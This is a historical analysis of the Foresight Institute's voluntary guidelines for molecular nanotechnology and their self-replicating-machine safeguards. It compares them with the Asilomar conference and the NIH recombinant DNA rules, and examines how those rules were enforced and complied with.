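One safeguard is to make a replicator depend on something that nature does not supply, such as a single artificial fuel or an artificial "vitamin" that the machine needs but cannot make. Suppose an accident releases a thousand replicators, along with enough vitamin for ten thousand copies. They would stop multiplying at eleven thousand, however much other material surrounds them. The safeguard fails if the substance exists in the environment after all, or if someone supplies it on purpose.

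Another safeguard is to control replicators by broadcast, so that a machine out of range of the transmitter cannot copy itself. This also makes evolution difficult, because the operator keeps the design and a faulty machine has no altered blueprint to pass on. The drafters suggested that some machines should need the broadcast to operate, not just to copy themselves. At Stanford, Jacobstein also described devices that switch off by default, like a machine that stops when the operator lifts a foot from its pedal.

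Some replicators might need to carry their own blueprints. The drafters proposed encrypting these, or storing them in a scrambled form that the machine decodes before it builds. Evolution depends on small copying errors that leave an organism working but slightly changed, and sometimes better at surviving. One wrong digit in an unencrypted blueprint might only lengthen one part, but with suitable encryption the same error turns the whole decoded blueprint into nonsense, so the damaged copy cannot build anything. The cipher has to mix the whole blueprint together, because one that worked on small separate blocks would scramble only the block containing the error.

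This protects against accidents, but anyone who holds the key can still change the design and encrypt it again. A separate guideline proposed encrypting the instructions to discourage "irresponsible proliferation and piracy", which would protect a company's property as well as the public. The physicist Freeman Dyson, whose comments Freitas and Merkle print, thought the most interesting idea in the document was using encryption to prevent hijacking. He wondered whether living cells had evolved something similar to keep viruses from taking them over.

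Designers could also program a termination date, after which a machine stops working. If the date leaves time for only twenty doublings, one escaped replicator can produce at most about a million machines. This safeguard also depends on accurate copying, because every copy must inherit the date correctly. Another idea was to run the control signals through the whole device, so that a piece that broke off could not keep working by itself.

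Audit trails, which record what a replicating system has made, would help investigators trace a machine to its source but would not stop an escape. The drafters also wanted replicating systems designed to be traceable. The principle on liability depends on such tracing.

Freitas and Merkle argue that designers can combine dozens of such safeguards and make a malfunction as unlikely as they wish. If two safeguards each fail once in a thousand cases, and their failures are independent, both will fail together about once in a million. But a design error that disables one safeguard may disable the other, and a person who wants an unsafe replicator can leave both out. Nobody could measure any of these failure rates, because nobody had built a replicator. The abstract of a later talk, Jacobstein's *Technical Considerations in the Foresight Guidelines for Nanotechnology Development*, still listed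 the technical strengths and weaknesses of the safeguards among the questions to address, along with whether the drafters were right that self-replicating assemblers were possible in theory.

### Bans, insurance and access

The participants as a group did not endorse a treaty. They acknowledged that adding molecular nanotechnology to the treaties on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons might seem appropriate, but feared that only the United States and other countries that followed the rules would suffer. They made a similar argument against a ban. A ban that was 100 per cent effective could in theory avoid the risks, but one that was 99.99 per cent effective would leave development to the 0.01 per cent who ignored it.

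The argument is strong if one uncooperative developer can do unlimited damage, as an autonomous replicator might. But it applies equally to voluntary guidelines, which the same developer could ignore more easily. The drafters therefore needed another reason to prefer guidelines, and they hoped that responsible developers would produce benefits and defences that a ban would prevent. Whether they were right depended on whether the defences would arrive in time, and Burch reported little optimism about that.

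The drafters wanted to give developers reasons to cooperate rather than impose a ban. Companies that certified their compliance might get insurance discounts. Whenever possible, only responsible actors that had agreed to use the guidelines should receive the capability to develop molecular manufacturing. Governments, companies and individuals that refused should be at a disadvantage in access to intellectual property, technology and markets. These restrictions would not apply to finished products that met the guidelines, so a customer could buy a machine's output even if they could not obtain the machine.

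This plan works if membership is valuable, meaning that members own something outsiders need and cannot make for themselves. In 1999 no member of the Foresight community had an assembler to withhold.

### The debate over publication and Bill Joy's part in it

Jacobstein led discussions of the draft at Foresight meetings in May and November 1999, as the group had planned. In June, Merkle attached the draft to his testimony for a House of Representatives subcommittee hearing on nanotechnology. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) reported that four witnesses told supportive legislators the research was promising. Anyone who looked up the testimony could therefore have read the draft a year before the Foresight Institute published it. The participants' remaining disagreement was over whether the text was developed enough for wide publication.

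They were still debating this when *Wired* magazine printed "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in April 2000. The article, by Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, drew public attention to the dangers of self-replicating technologies. In *Governance of Innovation in the Biosciences*, the American Academy of Arts and Sciences says Joy considered existing legal, economic and social controls on new technology dangerously inadequate.

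The sponsors do not explain how Joy's article affected the debate, but the article probably made it harder to keep waiting for a better text. By the time they issued the programme for their meeting of 19–21 May in Palo Alto, Freitas had criticised the draft guidelines, Merkle and Jacobstein had revised them, and the sponsors had decided to revise them once more and then publish them.

The sponsors invited Joy to the session in May where Jacobstein led a discussion of version 3.6. Joy made several suggestions, and the Foresight Institute singles out the proposal to require developers to hold insurance. Jacobstein took account of this and other comments in version 3.7, but the published guideline is milder. It suggests that insurance discounts "could" reward compliance but does not require anyone to buy insurance. Insurance requirements appear only in a list of possible ways to enforce future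 versions.

The Foresight Institute released version 3.7 of the guidelines on 14 June 2000, with an endorsement from the nanotechnology company Zyvex. Readers could comment on individual lines with a program called Crit. Dyson thought the guidelines were perhaps "a bit too cautious" but added that the community could relax them later, as biologists had relaxed theirs. Freitas and Merkle considered the nanotechnology guidelines much more restrictive than the statement of principles that leading companies in engineered biology subscribed to.

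The sponsors wrote that the guidelines would eventually have to become specific enough to support a legally enforceable framework. They imagined laboratory certification, unannounced inspections, pressure from professional societies and stiff penalties. They also warned that overly strict rules could drive research underground.

### The scorecards of 2004

Jacobstein rewrote the guidelines as scorecards for version 4, which he presented in Washington in September 2004. He had noticed that industry and government were increasingly using self-assessment in their quality programmes. Professionals, companies and governments each had their own scorecard, on which they were to rate their compliance with every item from 0 (none) to 5 (high).

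| Who scores themselves | Items | Best score | An example of an item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology professionals | 8 | 40 | Developers design products with their whole life cycle in mind |
| Companies | 8 | 40 | Molecular manufacturing designs provide traceability and audit trails |
| Governments | 11 | 55 | Regulations distinguish between technologies with different risks |

The Foresight Institute hoped that the scorecards would move the discussion from "loose recommendations" to self-assessment. It acknowledged that the scoring was imprecise but argued that precision was not yet necessary. Nobody would check the scores, and there was no passing mark.

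A score on the company scorecard might reveal little about what a firm did. Four of the eight items concern avoiding self-replicating machines or designing them safely. A firm that made carbon nanotubes in 2004 had no such machines, so it could claim full marks on those items, half the possible total, without changing anything it did. The other items included one directly useful to such a firm, on controlling the risk that workers would inhale or absorb the tubes.

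Jacobstein had widened the guidelines to cover the nanoscale materials that companies were already selling, and version 4 called for early research on their toxicity. He also tightened the rule on replicators. Version 3.7 had allowed them if they could not multiply in nature. Under version 4, designers of molecular manufacturing systems were supposed to avoid them entirely, because Chris Phoenix and Drexler had argued in a 2004 paper that manufacturing did not need them. Other items allowed an exception in "approved and controlled circumstances". The scorecards for professionals and companies did not specify who would give approval, but under the one for governments, regulators were expected to do so when necessary.

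Glenn Reynolds, a law professor who had attended the Monterey workshop, contributed an analysis in which his students found that existing arms-control treaties might not cover weapons made with molecular nanotechnology. The new text still opposed adding the technology itself to those treaties because it was a way of making things, more like chemistry than chemical weapons. It accepted that particular weapons might belong there.

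### Version 6 and the problem of acceptance

Jacobstein wrote version 5 of the guidelines for a conference in October 2005, using comments from Joy, Rothblatt, Freitas and others. The following spring he revised it substantially into version 6, *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* (2006). Version 6 distinguished autonomous replicators from non-autonomous ones, such as machines controlled by broadcast. Jacobstein thought responsible organisations could make non-autonomous replicators as safe as they liked, and that these might be useful in medicine or environmental monitoring.

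He was less confident about deliberate abuse. He thought terrorists could, with considerable difficulty, build replicators that spread in nature, and that a determined opponent could get around most guidelines and built-in controls. He therefore proposed research on an "immune system" of defensive machines, possibly including non-autonomous replicators, that would detect and disable hostile machines. He acknowledged that a skilled attacker might turn such a system against itself, as in an autoimmune disease, and that attackers and defenders might keep adapting to each other.

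Jacobstein also became more confident about rules without legal force. In version 4 he had written that professional norms might "in some instances" be as effective as law at preventing unsafe practices. In version 6 he wrote that professional ethics and norms were "at least as effective". He cited no evidence for the stronger claim, and elsewhere in the document he conceded that the public would probably want oversight by elected representatives. Version 6 still left the planned legally enforceable framework to future versions.

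Rothblatt objected that the guidelines focused mostly on self-replication even though they described it as unnecessary and uneconomic, and therefore unlikely. James Lewis made a similar complaint in 2009, noting that version 6 still prohibited autonomous replicators. The sponsors had explained in version 4 that such machines were possible in theory and central to public concern. This justifies some rules about replicators, but it is a weaker reason for making replicators the main subject.

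The subject also made the guidelines harder to promote. In the background notes to version 6, Jacobstein repeated the original aim of having research organisations endorse and adopt them, and added a sentence that was not in versions 3.7 or 4: "Explicit discussion of long term risks and potential regulation of industry made acceptance difficult."

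## How closely did the Monterey workshop follow Asilomar?

The sponsors wanted research organisations to adopt the Foresight Institute's *Foresight Guidelines* voluntarily, and they had one example of researchers accepting such rules, the NIH Guidelines. Version 3.7 of the *Foresight Guidelines* cited them as a sign that "advance preparations are possible and can be effective". It noted that privately funded laboratories had kept submitting their plans for review when they had no obligation to, and judged that the NIH rules had worked, though the NIH had relaxed them over the years. It also admitted that the comparison was inexact, since molecular machines would differ from living organisms as a Boeing 747 differs from a sparrow. Jacobstein kept the passage almost unchanged in version 6, under the heading "Successful Precedent".

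The drafters never mentioned the Asilomar conference in version 3.7, so only other evidence can show whether they were following the conference or just the government rules that came out of it.

### Was Asilomar the model?

In his 2009 talk, Lewis claimed that the guidelines of 2000 "explicitly reference the precedent of Asilomar". Taken literally, this is wrong. Lewis probably thought of the NIH Guidelines as the result of Asilomar, which they largely were. But the NIH turned the scientists' precautions into rules and attached them to its grants. The Monterey drafters left out the government's role when they called the NIH Guidelines an example of "self-regulation".

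The participants' accounts are better evidence. The earliest is Greg Burch's mailing-list message about imitating the geneticists, which he wrote before the sponsors had published anything. Reynolds is more explicit in *Nanotechnology and Regulatory Policy* (2003), writing that the Foresight Institute held the workshop "with the Asilomar experience as a guide" and describing the guidelines as "consciously modeled" on the regulation of biotechnology.

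Reynolds compared three policies for nanotechnology: a ban, confining the research to the military, and modest regulation with open civilian research. He recommended modest regulation because he thought it had worked for biotechnology, which he called the last century's most successful example of technology control. He therefore had a reason to stress the workshop's resemblance to Asilomar, but his account agrees with that of Burch, who was not defending a policy in a law journal. The biologists' example almost certainly influenced the workshop. Neither Reynolds nor the drafters of version 3.7 give Asilomar's nearness as a reason for meeting in Monterey.

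The biologists' influence on the content of the rules is harder to see. Freitas and Merkle call the principles only "crudely analogous" to the NIH Guidelines, and their history of the safeguards begins with Drexler's 1986 book. The worry about replicators predates Asilomar. Freitas and Merkle quote a 1972 lecture in which Freeman Dyson imagined an "egg machine" that would grow into an industrial complex able to build cities or raise chickens. Dyson warned that careless use of such machines offered "a rapid road to ecological disaster". Nanotechnologists therefore had their own sources for the warning and for many of the remedies, and took from biology mainly an argument that a field could govern itself.

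Asilomar was also weaker evidence for preparing far in advance than the drafters thought. Grace looked for signs that anyone there was trying to prevent dangers fifteen or more years away, and found almost none. David Baltimore told her that the participants spent little time on dangers more than about five years away, because existing techniques gave them enough to worry about. He also knew of nobody who had predicted the easy new methods of joining DNA. Asilomar is good evidence that scientists can respond quickly to a danger that has just come within reach, but the Monterey group was trying to write rules decades before anyone could break them, and biology offered no example of that.

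### How the organisers chose the biologists

Peterson counts 153 participants at Asilomar: 83 molecular biologists from the United States, 50 from other countries, 16 journalists and 4 lawyers. Some of the foreign scientists came from the Soviet Union.

Paul Berg asked his fellow organisers and the heads of the three working groups for names, then sent them a list of about 150 scientists for comment. The working groups had also formed largely through acquaintance. Richard Novick, who led the plasmid group, recruited the members of a plasmid-naming committee he already sat on. The organisers took some care over potential bias. They chose Aaron Shatkin to lead the virus group because he knew about tumour viruses but was not working on them at the time, so colleagues might regard him as open-minded.

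The Asilomar organizers also wanted scientists from companies, because industrial production would involve much larger volumes of bacteria than laboratory research. Senior researchers came from General Electric, Merck, Roche and Searle. Roger Dworkin, whose talk on liability alarmed many of the participants, was there because he had heard about the conference and written to Berg to ask to speak.

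The organisers had more trouble including political critics of science. At least some of them wanted scientists who had spoken out on the social effects of research, and they invited Jonathan Beckwith, a Harvard microbiologist who belonged to Science for the People, an organisation of politically radical scientists. Beckwith couldn't come and suggested a younger colleague from the same organisation. The organisers declined because they wanted senior scientists rather than representatives of particular groups. Jonathan King, an MIT geneticist who had also taken public positions on social questions, did not attend either. Berg and Baltimore believed he had been invited, but King said he had not.

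### The twelve at Monterey

The Foresight Institute listed its twelve participants by name, without jobs or employers. Other records identify six of them:

| Participant | What the records show |
|---|---|
| Greg Burch | Lawyer |
| K. Eric Drexler | Engineer and author of *Engines of Creation* |
| Neil Jacobstein | Chairman of the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing by January 2000 |
| Ralph Merkle | Senior scientist at the nanotechnology company Zyvex by June 2000 |
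| Christine Peterson | Cofounder of the Foresight Institute |
| Glenn Reynolds | Law professor at the University of Tennessee |

Christine Peterson was the institute's president by 2003, when she testified at a U.S. House hearing. The other six participants were James Bennett, Tanya Jones, Mark Miller, Ed Niehaus, Pat Parker and Philippe Van Nedervelde. Reynolds writes that the group included people from the scientific, defence, environmental and legal communities, but does not say who came from which. In the abstract of his later talk, Jacobstein called the participants "molecular nanotechnologists", a label that fits Drexler and Merkle better than the two lawyers.

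The guidelines do not explain how the sponsors chose these twelve people. At least three, Drexler, Christine Peterson and Jacobstein, had close ties to the sponsors. Robert Freitas and Bill Joy, who later influenced the text, were absent.

When Zyvex became the first company to endorse the guidelines, its chief executive, James Von Ehr, said he was pleased that two of his senior scientists (Merkle and Freitas) had helped to prepare them. Their involvement makes the endorsement weaker evidence of wider acceptance.

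Participants at Asilomar also had more to lose than those at Monterey. Many of the biologists at Asilomar would have to follow the rules when they got home, and Stanley Cohen and Ephraim Anderson objected loudly when they thought a colleague's wording would restrict their research. According to Grace, the medical researcher Henry Bourne, relying on Cohen and Boyer, later suggested that the atmosphere was so unpleasant that people were afraid to speak or vote honestly, though Cohen, at least, objected in front of everyone. Nobody at Monterey had a replicator experiment to give up, so the participants could agree on strict rules with little effect on their own work. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence that working researchers would accept the rules.

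### Were the groups too narrow?

Critics of Asilomar complained about the guest list and the agenda. Sheldon Krimsky, who wrote a history of the controversy called *Genetic Alchemy* (1982), argued that the participants had examined the hazards of experiments they themselves wanted to do but ignored commercial ventures and possible misuse of the technology outside universities. Grace also reports accusations that the organisers deliberately left out relevant experts, such as those in health and environmental sciences, so that most of those present had a strong interest in the research continuing.

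Krimsky was right about the agenda. Baltimore told the participants that they would not discuss biological warfare or whether anyone should do this research. One working group nevertheless warned about military uses and recommended an international treaty to ban them. Krimsky's criticism about commerce is too strong, since the organisers had invited company scientists and recommended postponing some large-scale work. The complaint about health experts also needs qualification, because Anderson ran a public health laboratory. But the basic conflict of interest remains, because the people who knew most about the experiments would also benefit most from doing them.

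Berg and Baltimore defended the narrow agenda. They told Grace that the conference had succeeded largely because they kept it to scientific questions, and they thought the same method would fail on a subject such as stem cell research, where people disagree about values. Berg also gave the reporters much of the credit, since their presence kept the conference from looking like "a secretive meeting of scientists". But reporters could only tell the public what the scientists had decided, whereas Science for the People wanted ordinary citizens to help decide which research went ahead.

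Lewis goes further in the organisers' defence. He thinks that if they had opened the meeting to a wider community and range of questions, they would never have settled the safety question, and biotechnology "might have been stillborn". This seems exaggerated, because the NIH consulted more widely before issuing its guidelines and was still able to issue them. It revived an advisory committee and gave it twenty members, including two college students, two ethicists, a judge, a former presidential adviser on consumer affairs and Robert Sinsheimer, a biologist who was critical of the research. It also invited groups such as the Sierra Club and the League of Women Voters to take part. Donald Fredrickson, the NIH director, wanted this consultation even though some scientists strongly opposed involving the public.

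The committee had a detailed scientific draft to work from, which the participants at Asilomar lacked. A public meeting in February 1975 might have gone as badly as Lewis feared, but he wonders whether a parallel series of discussions, with more people and more subjects, would have prevented some of the later controversy.

Leon Fuerth, former national security adviser to Vice President Al Gore, made a similar complaint at a gathering of the Foresight community in April 2002. He told the members that they talked as if government were not part of their lives. The whole country would debate these issues, he said, and most Americans would not sit still while an elite uploaded itself into "cyberspace paradise". He was responding to that meeting, not the Monterey workshop, but the workshop had been smaller and more private.

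Reynolds opened his article by quoting Fuerth's remarks, and he took them seriously. He conceded that the biologists' model had a drawback, because successful self-regulation may have left people with little reason to discuss genetically modified food until companies were already selling it, allowing opponents to take the initiative. He thought nanotechnology would avoid this problem because the public was already arguing about it. His examples included Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* and Prince Charles's concern about "grey goo".

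Reynolds also expected the guidelines to work as an "inoculation". He thought Congress tends to discover a new technology through exaggerated news stories and then act too fast, and that earlier thinking about the technology would restrain it. This addresses the fear of bad legislation, but it is a weaker answer to Fuerth, who argued that the public should have a say. The Foresight Institute did let anyone comment on its text online, and Jacobstein moderated seminars on it at the Aspen Institute between 2000 and 2003. In both cases, outsiders were responding to a draft that twelve invited people had written.

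### What the workshop borrowed

The table compares the main features of the two meetings.

| Feature | Asilomar | The Monterey workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 153, mostly working molecular biologists | 12, from science, defence, environmental work and law |
| State of the technology | In use since 1973 | Decades away, by the sponsors' estimate |
| Practitioners write the rules before outsiders do | Yes | Yes, though the technology had no practitioners yet |
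| Built-in safeguards | Weakened bacteria and vectors, with tests | Artificial "vitamins", broadcast control and encryption, with no tests possible |
| Revision | Expected, as evidence on the risks came in | Expected, mainly through comments and debate |
| Moratorium | About seven months, covering two types of experiment | None |
| Ranking by risk | Four levels of containment | None |
| Weapons and misuse | Kept off the agenda | Included |
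| Reporters | 16 | None listed |
| Body waiting for the result | The National Academy of Sciences and the NIH | None |

The Monterey drafters most clearly followed Asilomar in their timing. Like many of the biologists there, they wanted to act before governments did. In 2000 they left open whether further controls would be needed, and thought this might depend on how well voluntary controls worked. By 2006 Jacobstein was writing that some controls would certainly come, and that researchers should help make them well informed.

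Reynolds himself writes that a replicator that depends on something absent from nature is consistent with the physical and biological containment that biologists used. A weakened bacterium that cannot grow without a laboratory diet closely resembles a machine that cannot copy itself without an artificial vitamin. But biologists start with an organism that evolution has equipped to survive and remove abilities from it, while an engineer would start with nothing and could leave those abilities out. This is one reason to expect machines to be easier to restrain.

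Biologists could test their strains against the NIH's numerical limit. Testing mattered because, as Grace reports, the weakened *E. coli* turned out to be hardier than its designers had believed. Version 3.7 of the nanotechnology guidelines, by contrast, calls for research on safeguards but sets no standard for a safe design. A nanotechnologist who wanted to follow it could not have known how dependent on a vitamin a design had to be.

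The drafters also expected to revise their guidelines, and wrote that others would inevitably discuss and "perhaps substantively" change them. Reynolds compared this with the biologists' experience and called both sets of rules "only a start". But the NIH revised its rules in response to evidence, whereas the Foresight revisions came from readers' comments and theoretical papers. Without a replicator to study, the drafters could not find out whether they had been too cautious.

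### What the workshop left out

Monterey had no moratorium. This mattered because the biologists' moratorium, besides preventing accidents, had given them a reason to reach an agreement. They could not properly resume their experiments without one.

Peterson reports that some commentators think the Asilomar approach could work again if the research is truly new, nobody has a commercial interest in it yet, and few scientists are affected. Molecular nanotechnology in 1999 came close to meeting all three conditions, arguably closer than recombinant DNA, on which Stanford had already applied for a patent. But the conditions seem incomplete, because Asilomar also had people who urgently wanted the meeting to succeed so that they could go back to work.

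By 2003 others were proposing a pause in nanotechnology. Reynolds mentions the ETC Group, a Canadian organisation that called for a moratorium, and a study that Greenpeace commissioned from researchers at Imperial College London. The study described a moratorium as "unpractical and probably damaging" but warned that one might come anyway if the field failed to regulate itself.

Unlike the scientists at Asilomar, the workshop's drafters also did not rank research by risk. Berg said in 2008 that the suggestion to estimate the risk of each type of experiment and match the precautions to it "turned the debate around" at Asilomar. Novick's plasmid group had already proposed six classes of experiment. Class I covered those with known and insignificant hazards, class VI covered those too dangerous for anyone to do at the time, and the classes between them covered varying degrees of ignorance about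 the hazards. A biologist who thought cloning bacterial DNA was harmless and one who was frightened of tumour viruses therefore no longer had to agree on a single rule for both.

The Monterey drafters wrote that nanotechnology was a range of technologies with "radically different risk profiles" and that policy would eventually have to distinguish between them, but they did not sort the technologies into classes. In the summer of 1975, a biologist who wanted to clone frog DNA could learn from the Asilomar statement what kind of room and bacterium to use. A chemist in 2000 who was trying to position single molecules with a microscope would have found principles about responsibility and rules for self-replicating machines, but nothing about that experiment. Reynolds fairly described the document as "more like guidelines for formulating regulations than regulations themselves".

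The workshop's agenda was broader than Asilomar's. The drafters discussed weapons, arms-control treaties and the distribution of wealth to poor countries, all outside the agenda that Berg and Baltimore had defended. They also wrote legal liability into their principles, whereas the biologists at Asilomar had heard about it from visiting speakers on their last evening. Two of the twelve people at Monterey were lawyers, compared with four of the 153 at Asilomar, which may help explain the difference. The wider agenda was reasonable, because Burch and others thought deliberate abuse was a greater danger than accidents. But it also led the group into political questions, which Berg and Baltimore thought such a meeting could not settle.

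The workshop also had no audience. The 16 journalists at Asilomar had to stay for the whole conference and send nothing to their editors until it was over, so their articles could describe the arguments as well as the result. The Monterey participants put their text on the web sixteen months after they met. Reynolds cites a September 2000 *New York Times* article about the guidelines and a November 2001 description of the workshop itself in a trade newspaper. By then, anyone who wanted to know what the twelve had disagreed about had to rely on the participants' own accounts.

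The biologists also knew who would receive their conclusions, because the National Academy of Sciences had commissioned a report for the NIH. The Monterey group wrote its draft for the two institutes that had invited it, and the Foresight Institute presented the published version as the start of "an open discussion".

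## Why did one set of rules bind and the other not?

Funding is only part of the explanation. The NIH paid for most of the biologists' research and could stop paying, while the Foresight Institute funded no one's research. But the biologists kept a moratorium for seven months before any funder enforced anything, and companies that took no NIH money later followed the NIH Guidelines too. Nanotechnology was also about to get a large federal funder of its own when the Monterey workshop met.

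### A pause that nobody enforced

Paul Berg's committee had no power to enforce the moratorium it asked colleagues to observe in July 1974. David Baltimore, who signed the committee's letter, worried that such a small group could not bring one about, and there was no precedent for it. Two decades later Berg and Maxine Singer still maintained, in a passage that Grace quotes, that everyone had observed it. Both had helped to organise the response, so they may have remembered it favourably. But laboratories competing for the same results had reason to complain about a rival who started early, which makes it less likely that many breaches went unnoticed.

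The committee had also limited what it asked for. Baltimore later explained that the case against the two types of experiment was obvious enough for people to accept "without a lot of deep thinking". The case against cloning ordinary animal DNA was vaguer, and the committee feared that taking a strong line on it would lose support for the whole letter, so it asked only for caution.

Some of the signers were giving up their own experiments, which made the request harder to dismiss. The wait lasted well beyond the promised meeting for some biologists. James Watson recalled being depressed after Asilomar because he didn't know when his laboratory could start, and he put the eventual delay at about two years. Most of that delay came after the moratorium, under rules backed by the NIH.

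### The funding condition

The NIH Guidelines were legally weak. John Barkstrom, a legal writer whom Grace quotes, noted in 1985 that they did not have the status of a regulation, and that most people thought contract law was the only basis for enforcing them. An institution that wanted NIH money signed a Memorandum of Understanding and Agreement promising to follow the guidelines. If it broke the promise, the NIH could take the money away.

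At first, the condition did not apply to researchers funded by other sources, even other federal agencies. But Baltimore told Grace that the NIH supplied more than 90 per cent of research money at the time, presumably meaning academic biology, and that two private funders, the American Cancer Society and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, agreed to follow its lead. A biologist who disliked the rules therefore had few other places to apply.

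The National Science Foundation (NSF) also makes compliance with the guidelines a condition of its awards. The foundation's inspector general (NSF OIG 2021) describes an allegation that researchers had published experiments without the approval of a local biosafety committee. Expert advisers agreed that some of the experiments needed approval and that the existing approvals did not appear to cover them. The investigators found that the work had taken place at two universities, and they cleared the NSF-funded researcher because none of the experiments at his own university required approval. Enforcing a funding condition can depend on who did which experiments and where, because the obligation falls on particular people and institutions.

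Many scientists preferred this arrangement to the alternatives. Richard Roblin, one of the Asilomar organisers, observed that the lawyers' talks had made some participants more willing to accept a little regulation if it came from the NIH. They knew the NIH as a funder, and researchers largely wrote its rules, whereas the Department of Labor could send inspectors.

### What happened to people who broke the rules

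The first well-known test of the rules came from the race to clone the insulin gene. In early 1977 Axel Ullrich, a postdoctoral researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, put the rat insulin gene into bacteria using a plasmid that the NIH director had not yet certified. On 19 March he destroyed the bacteria on the advice of his laboratory chief, William Rutter. He then repeated the work with another plasmid, which the NIH certified on 18 April. It was technically inferior and less safe than the first, but legal. Rutter and his colleague Howard Goodman announced the result at a press conference on 23 May.

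The violation became public that autumn. The Harvard Crimson, a student newspaper, reported in *DNA Violations* (1977) that the experiment had created no hazard and that the researchers claimed to have destroyed the material as soon as they realised their error. It also reported that other scientists were asking how the group had finished so quickly under such strict rules, when a Harvard group doing similar experiments was taking much longer.

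The researchers' account left questions open. Rutter had discussed the problem with the NIH's deputy director, DeWitt Stetten, before Ullrich destroyed the bacteria, but senior NIH officials learned of the violation only when a reporter from *Science* telephoned. Perhaps Stetten had not passed the news on, or had not thought it needed investigating. At a Senate hearing, Adlai Stevenson of Illinois asked why the laboratory had taken so long to discover the mistake or act on it, and why no one had told the university's review committee for months. The immediate consequence for the laboratory was that it had to repeat the cloning.

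In December 1977 the NIH used its control over funding to enforce its rules. *NIH Withholds DNA Research Funds* (1977), another report from Harvard, describes how the agency barred Charles Thomas, a professor of biological chemistry there, from spending his grant on recombinant DNA research, though he could still use it for other work. Thomas had not filed his memorandum of agreement by the deadline of 15 November. The NIH noticed this only when the Environmental Defense Fund, an activist group, asked it to investigate whether he had broken the guidelines. Thomas must have known about the guidelines, since he sat on the committee that proposed them. In 1976 he had told a reporter that the dangers were "purely hypothetical".

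Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), faced a heavier penalty. In the summer of 1980 he used recombinant genes in experiments on patients in Israel and Italy, without permission from either his university or the NIH. After receiving information about the experiments, the NIH wrote to the university's chancellor on 8 September, about a month before the case became public. According to the Grant Appeals Board's *GAB Decision 340*, the government withheld $162,283 in funding, citing violations of both the NIH Guidelines and the federal regulations that protect human subjects. The case shows that a researcher could lose funding at home for work done abroad, but not how severely the NIH would have punished a breach of the guidelines alone.

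Other researchers went abroad without breaking any rule. In 1978 Walter Gilbert's team from Harvard travelled to England to make bacteria produce human insulin. The experiment was possible only there because the British rules were looser, according to the Harvard Crimson's *Sorry, It Sort of Leaked* (1978). It failed because rat DNA contaminated the human material, and the team ended up with the code for rat insulin. The team would have had little reason to make such a costly and inconvenient trip if the American rules had been easy to ignore.

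A journalist, an activist group and an informant brought the violations in the three American cases to the NIH's attention. The agency does not seem to have found any of them through its own inspections. The funding condition depended on other people to watch the laboratories, and it worked as well as it did partly because reporters and activists followed recombinant DNA closely.

### Companies, neighbours and the threat of law

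Companies had no NIH grants to lose, and many critics expected them to ignore the guidelines. Berg told Grace that companies complied more fully than almost any academic centre. He thought they were afraid of their neighbours, since their plants and laboratories were in ordinary communities. Protesters would have picketed a company, and perhaps closed it, if word had spread that it was avoiding the rules. Companies could also afford secure facilities more easily than universities. Baltimore also mentioned the threat of bad publicity, and added that companies respected the expertise of the people giving the advice.

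Berg and Baltimore claimed that everyone in industry complied, but the NIH could not have verified this. Both men were recalling events from about forty years earlier and had reason to be proud of the system. Berg also said that for the first five or even ten years, most corporate laboratories had nobody who knew how to use the technique, so some of the early compliance may have been easy because there was little work to regulate.

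Fear of liability is also a plausible motive for companies, but the direct evidence for it concerns the scientists at Asilomar. Roger Dworkin, the law professor who spoke there about lawsuits, recalled that points any lawyer would have found obvious struck the scientists as "novel, shocking and frightening". Robert Sinsheimer, a biologist in the audience, was disturbed that his colleagues seemed to worry more about paying damages than about giving somebody cancer. For companies, the motive is inferred. A firm that had ignored the accepted national precautions would have found it hard to persuade a court that it had taken reasonable care. Neither Berg nor Baltimore gave this reason when explaining why industry complied.

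The fear of local opposition was well founded. In the summer of 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held hearings on recombinant DNA research at Harvard and MIT. Singer told the council that the new NIH Guidelines were effective. The council imposed a three-month ban anyway, later extended it to six months, and created the Cambridge Experimental Review Board to oversee the research. Most of the board's members were not scientists.

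This gave the public a part in the decision, which the organisers of Asilomar had not done. A city can also regulate every laboratory within its limits, whoever pays for the work. Cambridge's council did restrict the research, though only for a few months, so the city is an exception to the National Library of Medicine's statement that none of the controls proposed at various levels of American government became law.

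Congress considered making the rules binding nationwide. Norman Latker, who dealt with patents at the NIH's parent department, warned universities in *Letter from Norman J. Latker to Holders of HEW Institutional Patent Agreements* that a proposed law would affect "all research plans in this area", including those without federal funding. He worried about how well the government would protect the information in those plans. Such a law would have covered the research that the NIH's contracts did not, and companies had an obvious interest in showing that it was unnecessary.

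Berg remembered a senator from Arkansas who called recombinant DNA research "the most dangerous work ever undertaken in this country" and wanted to prohibit it. He thought, in what he admitted was a cynical view, that the founding of the biotechnology company Genentech and its first sale of shares had ended the campaign, because legislators then saw an industry worth protecting. Scientists had also lobbied hard, and Singer wrote in 1976 that they were "all trying to stop any interest in legislation". The threat of legislation lasted long enough to give companies a motive to comply, then faded, whatever the reason, without producing a federal law.

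### Was there anyone to bind in nanotechnology?

Nobody was building replicators in 1999, so the central rule of the Foresight Guidelines applied to no existing laboratory. The guidelines still had a possible audience. Zyvex, which was working in the field, had endorsed them, and its chief executive, James Von Ehr, expected professional ethics to lead other developers to subscribe to them one by one. According to the Foresight Institute's press release, he also wanted grant-making agencies, "even military ones", to require a pledge of adherence before they funded advanced nanotechnology development.

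Von Ehr was proposing the same kind of leverage that the NIH had used. A pledge would have demanded little of his own company, which already supported the guidelines. But if a funder had been willing to ask for it, it could have reached researchers who had never heard of the Monterey workshop.

The most likely funder was already making plans. From 27 to 29 January 1999, three weeks before the Monterey workshop, more than 70 scientists, engineers and officials met in Washington to discuss the future of nanotechnology research. A federal working group sponsored the meeting as part of its task of setting priorities and advising on budgets, and its work led to the National Nanotechnology Initiative, the government's research programme. An abstract published by AVS, a scientific society concerned with materials and surfaces, lists the points on which the participants most nearly agreed:

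- Nanotechnology "does not yet exist" but would develop rapidly over the next decade.
- The field should avoid hype and extravagant promises.
- The government should support a broad range of basic research and not concentrate on particular applications too soon.
- Most of the money should go to individual researchers and small teams from several disciplines.

The list contains nothing about safety rules or self-replicating machines. The advice to avoid extravagant promises also made the new programme an awkward place for guidelines about machines that might multiply out of control, because a funder trying to make the programme respectable could easily see talk of such machines as extravagant.

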